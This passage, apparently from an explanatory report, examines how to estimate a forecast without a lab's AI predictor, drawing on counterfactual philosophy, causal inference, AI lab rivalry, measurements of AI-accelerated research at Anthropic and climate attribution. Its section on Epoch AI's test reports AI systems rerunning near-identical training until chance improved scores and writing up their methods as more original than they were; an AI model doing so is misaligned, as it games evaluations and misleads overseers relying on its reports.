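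The answer depends on what counts as similar, which Lewis left vague on purpose. He mentions the question of what Caesar would have done as a commander in the Korean War. One can say that he would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults. Each answer is right in some conversations, though nobody should give both at once. Similarly, someone thinking of a rival lab's ambitions may say that it would have built a predictor if the first lab hadn't, while someone thinking of its budget may say that it wouldn't have. Lewis considered this flexibility a virtue of his account, but for a lab that needs a single number, the account is incomplete until somebody specifies which similarities matter.

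Judging which world is closest to ours by overall resemblance would give a badly misleading p0. Kit Fine objected that Lewis's account makes "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" false, because a world where the button fails is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Similarly, the world most like ours without the lab's predictor is one where a rival immediately builds an identical one. We would therefore almost always conclude that a rival would have replaced the predictor, and the gap would be close to zero, whatever the rivals actually planned.

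Lewis replied by ranking what makes a world close to ours. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching as much of actual history as possible exactly, and then by avoiding even small violations. Approximate resemblance afterward counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, the closest world where Nixon presses the button matches ours until shortly before he does so. A few extra neurons fire, he presses it, and events then follow the laws of nature. The equivalent for the predictor is a small change in the managers' decision, after which rivals do whatever their situation leads them to do. They may still replace the predictor, but only if they had the means and the motive.

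This ranking causes problems when the supposition has no date. Hájek describes a case from the philosopher John Pollock in which somebody leaves a coat in a bar and two potential thieves pass it, one at ten o'clock and one at midnight. Neither takes it, though each might have. Lewis's ranking implies that if somebody had stolen the coat, it would have been the thief at midnight, because this preserves two more hours of actual history. "The lab never built its predictor" has no date either. The world that matches actual history longest is one where the project collapses just before completion, after the lab has spent the money and the rivals have reacted. That world is close to the one where the lab built the predictor and never switched it on, so the comparison would leave out much of the race.

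Another difficulty is deciding which later events to keep when imagining the world without the predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of someone who declines to bet on heads, after which the coin lands heads. Most people agree that this person would have won, so they keep the result of the toss even though it came after the decision not to bet. Lewis admitted that he didn't know why some later facts stay and others go. Newer accounts based on causal models keep the toss because it didn't depend on the bet. By this rule, a rival's later model release stays unless it was a reaction to the predictor. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing why the rival released the model.

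Hájek would replace similarity with chance. On his account, "if A had happened, C would have had probability p" is true when p was the chance of C given A at a "fork time", shortly but not too shortly before A. This suits forecasting because it produces a probability. A fair coin that nobody tossed would have had a 50 percent chance of landing heads, even if there is no fact about which side would have come up. Similarly, there may be a fact about how likely a rival lab was to build a predictor, even if there is no fact about what it would have done. As a rule of thumb, Hájek suggests choosing a fork time when the supposition was most likely to come true. If the supposition is that the original lab never built its predictor, that might be the budget meeting where managers came closest to rejecting the project.

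Other philosophers think there are definite facts about what would have happened. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, argues that some unobservable, basic facts about possibility make counterfactual statements true. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*. The dispute makes little practical difference to p0, since nobody could check a world model's answer against unobservable facts.

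Hájek's proposal is hard to apply in practice because few labs have ever built or rejected a predictor, so there is no long record from which to estimate the chance that a rival would have stepped in. There is also no law that gives this chance, as there is for the decay of an atom. Even with a fixed date, two careful forecasters could give different chances and have no good way to settle the disagreement.

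### Saying how the predictor is removed

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) criticize estimates of how many deaths obesity causes that don't specify how people would have become thinner. Two methods, such as diet and exercise, might give the same person the same body mass index but different chances of dying. Hernán and Taubman conclude that no one can answer the question meaningfully without a well-defined intervention.

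This means we have to specify how the predictor comes to be absent. A regulator could ban all such systems, the lab's managers could cancel their own, or the engineers could leave for a rival. The lab has no predictor in any of these cases, but the probability of automated research differs between them.

Pearl objected in a reply with almost the same title, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2015). He introduced the notation that became do(...), and he says it refers to an imaginary minimal intervention, whether or not anyone could carry it out. For example, nobody can change the air pressure in a tire without also changing the temperature, volume or amount of air, yet pressure clearly affects how bumpy the ride is. Real methods of changing a cause have side effects, which researchers must allow for when they estimate the cause's effect, but Pearl denies that these side effects make the cause's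 effect undefined. Anyone interested in a particular method can define a separate quantity for it.

He also argues that the general question is useful. If obesity affected nothing a person cared about, that person could turn down every drug whose only benefit was to reduce it, without studying each one. Likewise, managers may want to know whether their predictor matters at all before they compare ways of giving it up.

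Pearl's defense works better for tires than for predictors. Air pressure affects the ride in the same way no matter how the tire reached that pressure. But removing a predictor frees engineers and money, and where they go affects the forecast event. A causal model can include a rule for this, such as "the lab divides the money among its other projects", which gives do(not built) one definite answer within the model. But another model with a different rule could fit the same data equally well and give an equally definite answer. In the journal version of *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl accepts that body mass index is a crude stand-in for obesity, which should be described by many separate factors. A predictor's existence also combines many factors, including its answers, staff, budget and publicity.

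Hernán and Taubman's demand has the opposite weakness, because nobody can specify an absent world completely. VanderWeele (2018) offers a more manageable standard. He attributes the ambiguity of a hypothetical intervention to not specifying enough of the state of the world, at least as far as it affects the outcome. The question about 2028 therefore has to include where the engineers went, but it can leave out details that wouldn't affect the outcome. A lab can test whether the question is specific enough by adding further plausible details, asking again, and checking that p0 changes by no more than the noise.

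Some researchers follow a stricter rule, described in *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice*, and treat something as a cause only if there are well-defined interventions on it. Under this rule, a lab might ask about narrower events instead of its predictor's existence, such as the managers approving the project at a particular meeting or telling investors about it. These questions have clearer answers, though each covers only part of the predictor's influence.

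### How often would somebody else have done it?

History gives some idea of how common substitution is. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Merton, 1961) examines 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Merton suspected that other scientists would also have made many of the discoveries credited to one person, because scientists often abandon a project when they learn that somebody else has finished it.

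These lists show that substitution is common, but not how likely it is in a given case, because they leave out the inventions that nobody duplicated. Two inventions on the same line of a list may also differ in important ways. A rival's predictor might be less accurate than the lab's, or the rival's managers might trust it less.

It also matters how much later a rival's predictor would have arrived. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone papers on the same day, while Newton developed calculus roughly a decade before Leibniz. A rival's predictor that arrived a few weeks late would leave the 2028 forecast almost unchanged. One that arrived in 2029 would come too late to substitute for the lab's own predictor in that forecast, though it might remove most of the difference for a forecast about 2035. A lab should therefore ask both whether and when a replacement would have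 appeared.

There is also evidence that rivalry speeds up research. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who compete to be first to publish a protein's structure. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and researchers finished those structures sooner but with lower quality. If AI labs behave the same way, removing one could slow the others even if they were all working on the same thing.

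The best-known attempt to calculate what the world would have been like without a technology is *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), by the economic historian Robert Fogel. Many historians had called railroads indispensable to American growth. Fogel imagined the United States in 1890 without them, and estimated how much more it would have cost to move the same farm products by river, canal and wagon. He put the extra cost at less than 3 percent of the national product. He also considered how people would have adapted, and found that better roads and about 5,000 miles of feasible new canals would have reduced the cost further.

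Critics such as Peter McClelland and Paul David questioned the calculation. Fogel had used the prices that boats charged in 1890, when railroads carried much of the freight, and those prices might have been different if boats had carried everything. He had also left out some indirect benefits of railroads, such as those from larger-scale production. Half a century later, Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) calculated how removing the railroads would have affected each county's access to markets. They found that American farmland would have lost 60 percent of its value, and that Fogel's canals would have made up for little of the loss. But they estimated the annual loss at about 3 percent of national product, close to Fogel's figure.

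Fogel's work is encouraging for the comparison in one respect. He specified the year, goods and canals he meant, so his critics could challenge particular assumptions and recalculate. But he had decades of records on freight, prices and land, and canals were a familiar technology. A world model has much less information about how labs would manage without a predictor. Fogel also removed every railroad, which is like removing every lab's predictor. Removing one lab's predictor is more like removing one railroad company, and the effect of that would have depended on whether a competitor ran a line along the same route.

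### How AI labs have reacted to one another

Product releases provide the clearest evidence of rivalry between AI labs. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google responded by declaring a "code red", and The Decoder reports that this led to a major restructuring and eventually to the Gemini models. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also declared a code red. According to Fortune (2025), he told employees that the company would put more resources into ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its plans for advertising.

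Ten days after Altman's memo, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, less than a month after the previous version. This looks like a direct response to Google, and The Decoder had described OpenAI as rushing out a new model. But Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been building the model for many months, and that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its timing. OpenAI's executives also said that outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean it was finished before the code red. This timeline comes from OpenAI's own executives, and the company had an interest in not appearing to panic, so it doesn't settle whether the release was a response to Google.

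If Simo was right, GPT-5.2 would have appeared at about the same time without Gemini 3, and Google's release mainly led OpenAI to move people and computing power from other projects to ChatGPT. If The Decoder was right, Gemini 3 also brought GPT-5.2's release forward. A world model that learned only from the dates would probably overestimate Google's influence. Even reporters who questioned the executives directly couldn't establish what OpenAI would otherwise have done, even though the question concerned only one release over a few weeks.

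Labs have sometimes admitted to speeding up in response to rivals. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also says that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead. That argument assumes substitution, meaning that rivals would carry on with the work the pausing lab gave up.

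Race and substitution can also occur together. Google had announced its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 but had not released it widely when ChatGPT appeared. Without ChatGPT, Google would have had less reason to hurry, but it or another company would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually. Removing ChatGPT would therefore change a forecast about 2023 a lot and a forecast about 2030 much less.

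All these reactions were to public products or to the prospect of a rival's release. There is no direct evidence on whether rivals would react more or less strongly to a predictor that a lab uses only internally. They might react less, because they would see its effects only indirectly. But if it made the lab's research visibly faster, they might react more strongly than they would to another chatbot.

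### Choosing a world, giving a range or declining

A lab that has to report p0 can choose one version of the world without the predictor by convention. For example, it could suppose that managers narrowly rejected the project at a particular budget meeting, that the engineers stayed, and that the lab divided the money among its other projects in proportion to their budgets. The convention should specify what the lab does and leave the rivals' reactions to the world model. If it also stipulated whether rivals would build a replacement, it would decide in advance much of what the comparison is supposed to estimate.

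A convention is easiest to defend when its details come from a real decision. Managers deciding whether to close the project know where they would send the staff and money, so they can ask about that world. A convention also makes sense when a regulator wants to compare forecasts from many labs, because a somewhat arbitrary rule is still useful if everyone follows it. In that case the regulator should set the rule before seeing any answers, because a lab that chose its own could assume that the engineers join a rival, the only assumption in the earlier table that gives a gap below 0.10.

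The second option is to report p0 for several absent worlds. If we exclude the world without the lab, p0 in the earlier table ranges from 0.36 to 0.51 and the gap from 0.09 to 0.24. The lab would report that most versions of the question call for a flag and identify the one that doesn't. If every gap were above 0.10, the choice of world wouldn't affect the verdict. A range is best when readers have different purposes or when nobody knows how rivals would have reacted, as will usually be the case for forecasts about competing labs.

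An example from Hájek also supports giving a range. He finds that nearly everyone rejects the statement "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy", because they check each city separately. If Rome were much more likely, an average over the two could hide the fact that the statement is false for Baghdad. "If the two labs had not both built predictors" similarly covers three worlds, one with only the first lab's predictor, one with only the second's and one with neither. When either predictor is enough, the probabilities in these worlds are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.25, and a reader needs all three. Schwarz's *Paper on unspecific antecedents* disputes that Hájek's chance-based account can explain how people interpret such statements, but a lab can report the cases separately without settling that question.

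The width of the range depends on which worlds are listed. With enough far-fetched suppositions, almost any p0 becomes possible, so the lab should choose a short list of plausible ones beforehand. The lab also shouldn't present the range as a margin of error, because each answer has its own noise and the true probability for any one absent world could lie outside the range.

Including a world without either lab's predictor makes the range more informative. In the two-lab example, the loss from removing one predictor is 0 or 0.30, depending on how the labs affect each other. The loss from removing both is 0.35 in either case, because it doesn't depend on whether one lab would have replaced the other. It may therefore be possible to estimate the joint loss even when the individual losses can't be estimated. However, a world without any predictors is further from the data, and a world model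 may produce strange explanations for it.

The third option is to decline to give a number, which is defensible when plausible versions of the question lead to opposite conclusions and nobody has a reason to prefer one. Suppose every leading lab has organized its research around predictors for ten years. Without the first predictor, the labs might have had different owners, staff and goals, and some might not exist. A world model would still produce a figure, but small changes in the question's wording could move it from 0.2 to 0.7, and no convention would make one of those worlds the natural comparison. A lab should also decline if somebody wants to use p0 to blame one company and the answer depends almost entirely on whether a competitor would have stepped in.

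Difficulty alone isn't a good reason to decline to answer, because a wide range is still more useful to readers than no answer. Declining also doesn't show that the predictor has little influence. In the ten-year example, p0 is unclear because the predictor has affected so much. A lab that declines to estimate p0 should still publish p1, explain which details made p0 unstable, and answer any narrower question that is still clear. For instance, it could estimate what would happen if its predictor stopped answering questions for the next six months, since the lab's staff, budget and rivals would all start from where they are today.

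## How much do AI systems now speed up AI research?

The numbers for the 2028 question so far are invented, but researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems contribute to AI research at real labs. Their results roughly indicate how far apart p1 and p0 could be for a forecast of AI progress.

Some published figures give the share of research work that AI systems do. Others compare the current pace of progress with that of an earlier period, when AI systems helped less. A few compare people working with AI to similar people working without it over the same period. Only this last kind is similar to comparing p1 with p0, because changes in pace over time can also come from better chips, more staff or more money.

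### Anthropic's pace before and after October 2025

The most detailed look inside a lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, the lab that develops the Claude models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team studied Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, read surveys of its employees and interviewed about 15 of them.

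METR's main published measure was an index that combines many test results into one score. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that the score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

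The result depends on how one analyzes the tests and whether one includes unreleased models. METR's alternative methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other labs' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included Anthropic's latest internal models. With only the released models, one could still argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. METR considered more than the index and judged overall that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

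A faster pace doesn't show that AI caused it. METR concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the change, and guessed that AI help accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Public evidence therefore supports the doubling better than it supports any account of the cause, and comparing p1 with p0 requires knowing the cause.

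A forecaster also has to convert the 80 percent into a speedup factor. If the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would now be working at a pace of 1.2 without AI. Progress is therefore 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without AI. A forecaster who used 2 instead would credit AI with improvements that came from elsewhere.

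In August 2026, Anthropic published its own judgment that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is the right kind of comparison for p1 and p0, but the wording did not show how close the estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same document in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

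The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

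### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic also published an estimate that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this share, the oversight of AI agents, and the use of computing power as three things the public should be able to track.

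The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at the number. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then graded the degree of automation on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, developed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. "Led" is the level just below full autonomy, where the AI does most of a task from general instructions and a person supervises. None of the work reached full autonomy, but AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of it.

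How much AI speeds up research depends on more than the share of the work it does. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, projects would take 74 percent as long, and research would be about 1.35 times as fast. If supervising the AI took people as long as doing that work themselves, the pace wouldn't change. If AI also helped with most of the remaining tasks, as Anthropic's 90 percent figure suggests, the pace could more than double.

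The amount of code that a lab produces is just as hard to convert into a research speedup. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. According to one reply to Kwa, if coding took half of everyone's time and each result needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the output of code. An eightfold increase would then mean that people now write more code per result, perhaps to try ideas that they would once have dismissed without a test. Another reply gives the example of a team that tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

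Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could do a whole research project alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had internet access or had seen the human researchers' paper.

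On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method didn't help. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups made the methods look more original and useful than they were. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the human method's results even though they already had information about it. Similarly, none of the runs by the AI company Prime Intellect's agents in August 2026 produced a fundamentally new method.

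These results are compatible with a doubling of Anthropic's pace. A lab can move much faster when agents write code and run experiments, even if people still choose the ideas and check the conclusions. Anthropic's internal models in October were also newer than the two that Epoch AI tested first. But the misleading write-ups mean that people have to spend time checking the work. They are also a reason for some caution about the 26 percent figure, because the grader in that case was also a model, though it judged how a task was done and not how well.

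### People with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure what AI adds is to randomly assign who may use it, since this works like an intervention.

METR (2025) ran a trial of this kind with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI, although they believed it made them faster. The trial covered the tools of early 2025, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

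METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 who had taken part in the first trial finished 18 percent sooner with AI (interval: 38 percent sooner to 9 percent later). The 47 newcomers finished 4 percent sooner (interval: 15 percent sooner to 9 percent later). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

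The same difficulty will affect any attempt to measure p0 directly. The more people depend on a system, the fewer will agree to give it up for a study, and those who agree will tend to gain least from it.

Labs can survey their employees instead, but the answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and criticized its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. In its own larger survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because AI can encourage people to do extra tasks that are quick with AI but not worth doing without it. These tasks raise measured speed more than they raise the value of the work.

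METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot, gave all participants the same task so that they couldn't hold back tasks that suit AI. They had eight hours of active work to make a program for training language models run faster. The pilot randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making the Fable 5 group 1.8 times as fast.

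Of all these studies, the pilot comes closest to removing one system while others remain. But the participants without Fable 5 got an older model from the same company rather than the best remaining alternative, which might have come from a rival. Also, only a few people went without Fable 5, and only for one task. If a whole lab lost its best model, its research plans, funding and competitors' behavior could change too. There is no published estimate of how AI progress would change if a single system disappeared and its rivals stayed.

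### The speed multiplier in timeline models

People who forecast when AI systems will reach some level often use an AI research speed multiplier, defined as

M = (pace of progress with AI help) / (pace of the same lab in the same period without AI help).

A multiplier of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a multiplier of 2 means the lab does in one week what would otherwise take two. In principle this is the right comparison for p1 and p0, although M is a ratio of speeds, not probabilities.

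Its size depends on what "progress" refers to, and much of the apparent disagreement between estimates comes from this:

| What becomes faster | Estimated multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' work | More than 2 | Kwa, from the amount of code |
| Researchers' work | 4 to 9, perhaps 10 | Cotra, working back from a doubled pace of progress |
| Researchers' work | About 12 | Informal reports by Anthropic staff, cited by Cotra |
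| Progress in AI capabilities | 1.7 | Lifland and colleagues, from METR's assessment |

The last estimate comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. They used two figures from METR, its doubling and its guess of 80 percent.

Cotra's calculation shows why the researchers' multiplier must be much larger than the one for capabilities. Capabilities improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each contributed half of the old pace and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total pace, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

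Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of each, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra suggests that researchers may now have to work about 10 times as fast.

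The calculation fits what Anthropic's staff report surprisingly well, but it depends on METR being right about the doubling and its cause, so it can't confirm either. It also depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If researchers counted for two thirds of the result instead of half, they would need to work only about 5 times as fast, not 9, for methods to improve three times as fast.

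Forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts within days. Daniel Kokotajlo, until then the most bullish of them, had given a 50 percent chance that AI systems would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down.

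Their earlier model, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), shows why a change in the present multiplier can move a forecast so far. The paper's preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at leading labs, subtracts 1 so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. A multiplier of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5, so a lab that turns out to be at 2 instead of 1.5 is one doubling ahead of schedule.

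### From a speed-up to a gap

Suppose an AI capability requires three more years of research at the old pace. At double that pace, it takes 1.5 years. The speedup changes the answer to "will it arrive within two years?" from no to yes, but the answer to "will it arrive within five years?" is yes at either pace.

Work that takes W years at the old pace takes W/m years if research is m times as fast, so three years of work fits into two only if m is at least 1.5. At METR's estimate of 1.9, the work takes about 1.6 years, but at its estimate of 1.4, which includes other labs' models, it takes about 2.1 years.

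Nobody knows exactly how much work remains, so a forecast needs a probability for each amount. Let F(t) be the probability that t years at the old pace would be enough. Then the probability that the capability arrives within T years is F(T) at the old pace and F(mT) at the faster one. Suppose F is 3 percent for one year, 15 for two, 50 for three, 78 for four, 90 for five, 95 for six and 99 for ten. Doubling the pace has these effects:

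| Deadline | Old pace | Double pace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 15% | 12 points |
| 2 years | 15% | 78% | 63 points |
| 3 years | 50% | 95% | 45 points |
| 5 years | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

The same speed-up produces a very wide gap for a two-year deadline and a small one for a five-year deadline, although the five-year gap is still large in log-odds. A lab that wants to know whether AI affects its forecasts should therefore test nearer dates as well as distant ones.

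The table compares the present pace with the old one, so it doesn't yet compare p1 with p0. METR guesses that without AI, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times the old pace. It would then do 2.4 years' worth of work in two years, which gives a probability of about 29 percent if F rises evenly between the second and third year. AI would account for 49 of the 63 points, and other improvements for 14.

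The calculation also assumes that all the work becomes faster. If half of the three years goes into waiting for chips, doubling the pace of research saves only nine months. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. If the pace keeps rising, the work finishes sooner. A lab whose research is twice as fast in the first year and four times as fast in the second finishes three years of work in 15 months. These numbers are not much use for forecasting an AI law, because faster research doesn't make a legislature work faster.

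### A predictor that only advises

All these speed-ups come from AI systems that write code, run experiments and analyze results. The predictor does none of this, and removing it would leave the lab's agents in place. The multiplier of 1.7 is an estimate for all AI help, so the predictor's own influence could be much smaller.

Cotra's model can give a rough guess of how much advice might contribute. Suppose the predictor's forecasts let the lab skip a fifth of its experiments, all of which would have taught it nothing. The same computing power then supports 1.25 times as many useful experiments. If the pace of new methods varies with the square root of that number, new methods arrive about 12 percent faster. If methods contribute half of overall progress, overall progress is about 6 percent faster. Within two years the lab would do 2.12 years' worth of work, and the probability in the table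 would rise from 15 to about 19 percent. This 4-point gap is below even the lower of the earlier noise thresholds, 6 points.

In the running example, the predictor's answers have a larger effect, raising the probability of automated research from 50 to 60 percent. With the same F, the answers would have to speed up research by about 12 percent to do this, twice as much as in the calculation above. Skipping poor experiments could provide half of that speedup. The rest would have to come from elsewhere, such as the extra computers that the managers buy after reading the forecast.

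A predictor's advice could also matter more as agents take over more of the work. The agents in Epoch AI's test had plenty of computing power but chose poor ideas and misjudged their own results, and a reliable predictor might help with both. If so, removing the predictor would also make the agents less productive, and part of their speed-up would count toward the difference between the worlds with and without it. The size of that part would depend on whether the lab could buy similar advice from a competitor.

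## How could the two answers be checked?

At the end of 2028 the managers will learn whether AI systems do most of the research at a leading lab. That outcome will be some evidence about p1, which describes the world the managers live in, but very little about p0, because nobody will see how 2028 would have turned out without the predictor.

A single outcome can't show whether p1 was right either, but a lab can collect hundreds of forecasts and check whether events that the predictor rated at 60 percent happen about 60 percent of the time. There is no record of outcomes to check p0 against, so a predictor could be excellent at p1 and wrong about every p0 without any sign of the errors in its track record.

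Climate scientists have the same problem when they estimate what caused a heatwave. *Attributing extreme-event probability to a source variable* (2026) estimates how much soil moisture contributed to the 2003 European and 2010 Russian heatwaves, and states that no real intervention exists to validate the result. Climate scientists can still test parts of such estimates, and a lab could copy some of their methods.

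### Weather without human emissions

To find out how emissions affect the chance of a heatwave, researchers run a climate model many times with human influences and many times with only natural ones, such as volcanic eruptions. They compare how often each set of runs produces heat as extreme as the real event. In *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026), for example, the runs with human influences follow the historical record to 2014 and a standard emissions scenario from then to 2020.

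Barnes, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves*, used this method for England and Wales. They measured the June heatwave by its hottest three days and estimated how often such heat would return:

| Event | With human influence | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat this extreme at any time of year | Every 26 years | Every 147 years | 5.7 |
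| Heat this extreme in June | Every 463 years | Every 7,275 years | 15.7 |

For heat at any time of year, the yearly probabilities are 3.9 percent and 0.7 percent, so the attributable fraction is about 83 percent. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two probabilities is 4.5 to 7.3. For June alone, the interval is much wider, 7.2 to 51.7, because the model produced so few cases. Both rows use the same weather and differ only in how they define the event.

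Barnes and colleagues could check the world with human influence against real temperatures. A statistical analysis of temperature data gave a return period of about 20 years (range 9 to 88), which is compatible with the model's estimate of 26 years.

They had no such check for the world without human influence, but temperature records cover decades when the planet was cooler. In 1976 it was about 1.1°C cooler than in 2026. According to four temperature datasets, the most extreme three-day heat in England and Wales has since become 2 to 3°C hotter. In the climate model, human influence added only 1.7°C to the June heatwave. Part of this difference may come from different statistical methods and from the model runs representing 2017 to 2024 rather than 2026. Barnes and colleagues note that extreme heat has increased faster in reality than in climate models, so they regard the model's estimate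 as conservative.

The climate model gave a reasonable return period for the present world but seems to have underestimated how much that world had changed. A lab that checked only p1 could miss the same kind of error in the difference between p1 and p0.

Researchers can also test the statistical method on artificial data. *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) generates artificial temperature records and artificial climate models from known parameters. Each artificial model departs from the truth by about as much as real climate models differ from one another. Because the true ratio is known, researchers can check how close the method's estimate comes to it.

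A world model of AI labs lacks most of these advantages. The laws of physics are the same with and without human emissions, and scientists have tested them in many other settings. Nobody has comparable laws for how investors respond to a predictor. Bengio and colleagues make a similar assumption for the Scientist AI, that the same causal mechanisms produce past and future events. This is reasonable for rain in Montreal, but the past may contain no close match for a lab's reaction to the first predictor of its kind. The temperature record also includes many summers in a cooler climate, while the history of AI includes only a few years before labs began using AI in their research, and much else was different then.

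A closer parallel to removing one lab's predictor is removing one company's emissions. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025) did this for the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. It found that, depending on the company, each one's emissions were enough to make possible 16 to 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate. According to Carbon Brief's *Study links world’s top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense heatwaves*, Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, although they added only 0.04°C on average to the 213 heatwaves in the study. Ratios can become this large when the event would otherwise have been almost impossible. Scientific American notes that many of the single-company estimates are very uncertain because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

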